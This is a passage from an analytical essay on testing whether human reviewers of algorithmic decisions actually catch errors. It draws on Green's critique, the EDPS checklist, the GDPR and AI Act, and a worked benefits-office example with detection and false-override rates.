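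Green describes a case in Detroit in which police wrongly arrested a Black man after a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system. The EDPS checklist recommends looking for the underlying causes after each failure. In Detroit, that search would have had to include the decision to buy the system.

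### Redesign, automation or abandonment

The office should decide before the test which results would make it change the procedure, and it has to allow for uncertainty in those results. A team with a detection rate of 30% and a false-override rate of 7% leaves 196 errors, four fewer than without review. Given the margins of error calculated above, the team could easily be adding errors overall, so the office should collect more cases before it claims that review reduces them.

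Redesign makes sense when the tests identify an obstacle the office can remove. If the detection rate rises from 10% to 50% once the screen displays the tenancy agreement, the office should change the screen before it replaces the staff. Sometimes it is better to fix the software first. If a single misread field causes 120 of the 200 wrong refusals, correcting how the software reads that field removes more errors than Team A does by reviewing all 1,000 files.

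The EDPS checklist says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until someone has properly reduced the risks. By that standard, software that is wrong in one out of five refusals it recommends should be withdrawn for repair, however good the reviewers are.

Full automation with a right of appeal is worth considering when the rules leave little room for judgement, the software is very accurate and reviewers add as many errors as they remove. Green also favours mainly algorithmic decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and little discretion is needed, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. The office would still need a legal basis under Article 22 and would have to recheck a random sample of uncontested refusals.

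The office should abandon the software if staff do equally well without it and the time it saves does not justify the remaining risks. Green would also leave a decision entirely to people if it requires much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. Green thinks some uses should stop even if a test goes well, because the objection is to their purpose. For example, people who oppose police surveillance itself would still object to more accurate facial recognition, since it would make the surveillance more effective.

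### Proof before adoption

Few organisations will volunteer for tests that might show their reviewers to be ineffective. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and found none that required a prior test of how people and the algorithm work together. Green wants public agencies to produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

Green worries mainly that such policies make flawed systems acceptable. An agency can praise software for being more objective than its staff and, when critics point to errors, reply that the staff have the final say. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm's precision but called it only a "second opinion". Having a reviewer then protects the agency from criticism, even if the reviewer misses errors that harm applicants.

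Under Green's proposal, the agency first publishes a justification for using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or an elected body then has to approve the justification. Green models this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Monitoring continues after approval, since people may come to use the software differently.

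Waiting for proof that a review procedure works can prolong avoidable errors. Suppose the benefits office's staff make 150 errors per 1,000 cases without software and would make 100 with Team A's procedure. At 1,000 cases a month, a six-month delay then causes 300 avoidable errors. But if the office adopts Team B's procedure untested, it makes 110 additional errors every month until someone notices. The case for requiring proof first is therefore strongest where errors are serious and hard to detect afterwards, as they are when the people affected don't appeal.

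Public approval suits a city council better than a bank, and elected members may not be able to judge a statistical report. A law could require the evidence without requiring a vote. The Dutch draft already advises, but does not require, organisations to test an algorithm together with its reviewers before deployment and record the results in the data protection impact assessment. The test should cover how much time reviewers need and what information they lack.

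Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more optimistic than Green about what reviewers can do. They read the research as mixed and point to designs that have improved accuracy. In one, the software produces a short list of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the list has only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. Restricting people's choices in this way made their decisions more accurate for some tasks.

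"On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs causal power, meaning the ability to change what happens, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation and the possible remedies. The reviewer also needs self-control, which exhaustion or boredom can undermine, and fitting intentions, such as wanting to prevent harm to applicants.

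These conditions help explain a bad result. Team B may be unable to open the tenancy agreement, too tired to read it, or under pressure to keep spending down, and each problem calls for a different remedy. But checking the conditions can't replace a test. Reviewers need "sufficient" knowledge, and the only convincing way to show that a case worker knows enough to find errors is to test whether they do.

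### Checklists and missing standards

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. People usually try to address this with checklists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 of the AI Act into guiding questions for hiring systems, including whether the interface helps reduce automation bias and whether more than one person oversees each case.

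Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear result. That would save money, but it could miss the most worrying organisations, those with perfect paperwork but reviewers who miss the errors. It would be better to base the requirement for an experiment on how many people the decisions affect and how serious an error would be.

Small organisations can fairly object that testing takes too much staff time. The seeded files take 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks for one person, excluding the time needed to prepare the files and analyse the results. A national agency can easily spare that time, but a town with three case workers cannot, and would take years to collect enough cases. Several towns with the same software could pool their results if their screens, workloads and instructions were similar. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody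 has settled how often to repeat a test after updates or staff changes.

The validity of a test is harder to establish when people disagree about the right answer. Whether someone is entitled to rent support has a fairly definite answer, but no employer can satisfy every definition of fair hiring at once. The employer must state which definition it used in the test, and a good result will not persuade someone who prefers another.

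Langer and colleagues reported in 2025 that standards for testing oversight were still under development. They named a trustworthiness framework from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and an international draft, ISO/IEC 42105. They warned that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards.

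Once the EU has officially published the reference of a harmonised European standard, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. If the standard only requires training materials and a stop button, a provider could gain that presumption without measuring any reviewer's performance. A standard for providers also can't guarantee good review at the benefits office, which sets its own caseload.

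A standard could require organisations to publish the detection rate and the false-override rate, with margins of error and an account of how testers established the right answers. It would not have to set one minimum detection rate for every use. The EDPS checklist gives the detection rate and the override frequency as examples of performance indicators, but an organisation can calculate the false-override rate from these only if it also knows what share of its recommendations are wrong. At the benefits office, where that share is 20%, Team C's detection rate of 80% and override rate of 28% imply a false-override rate of 15%.
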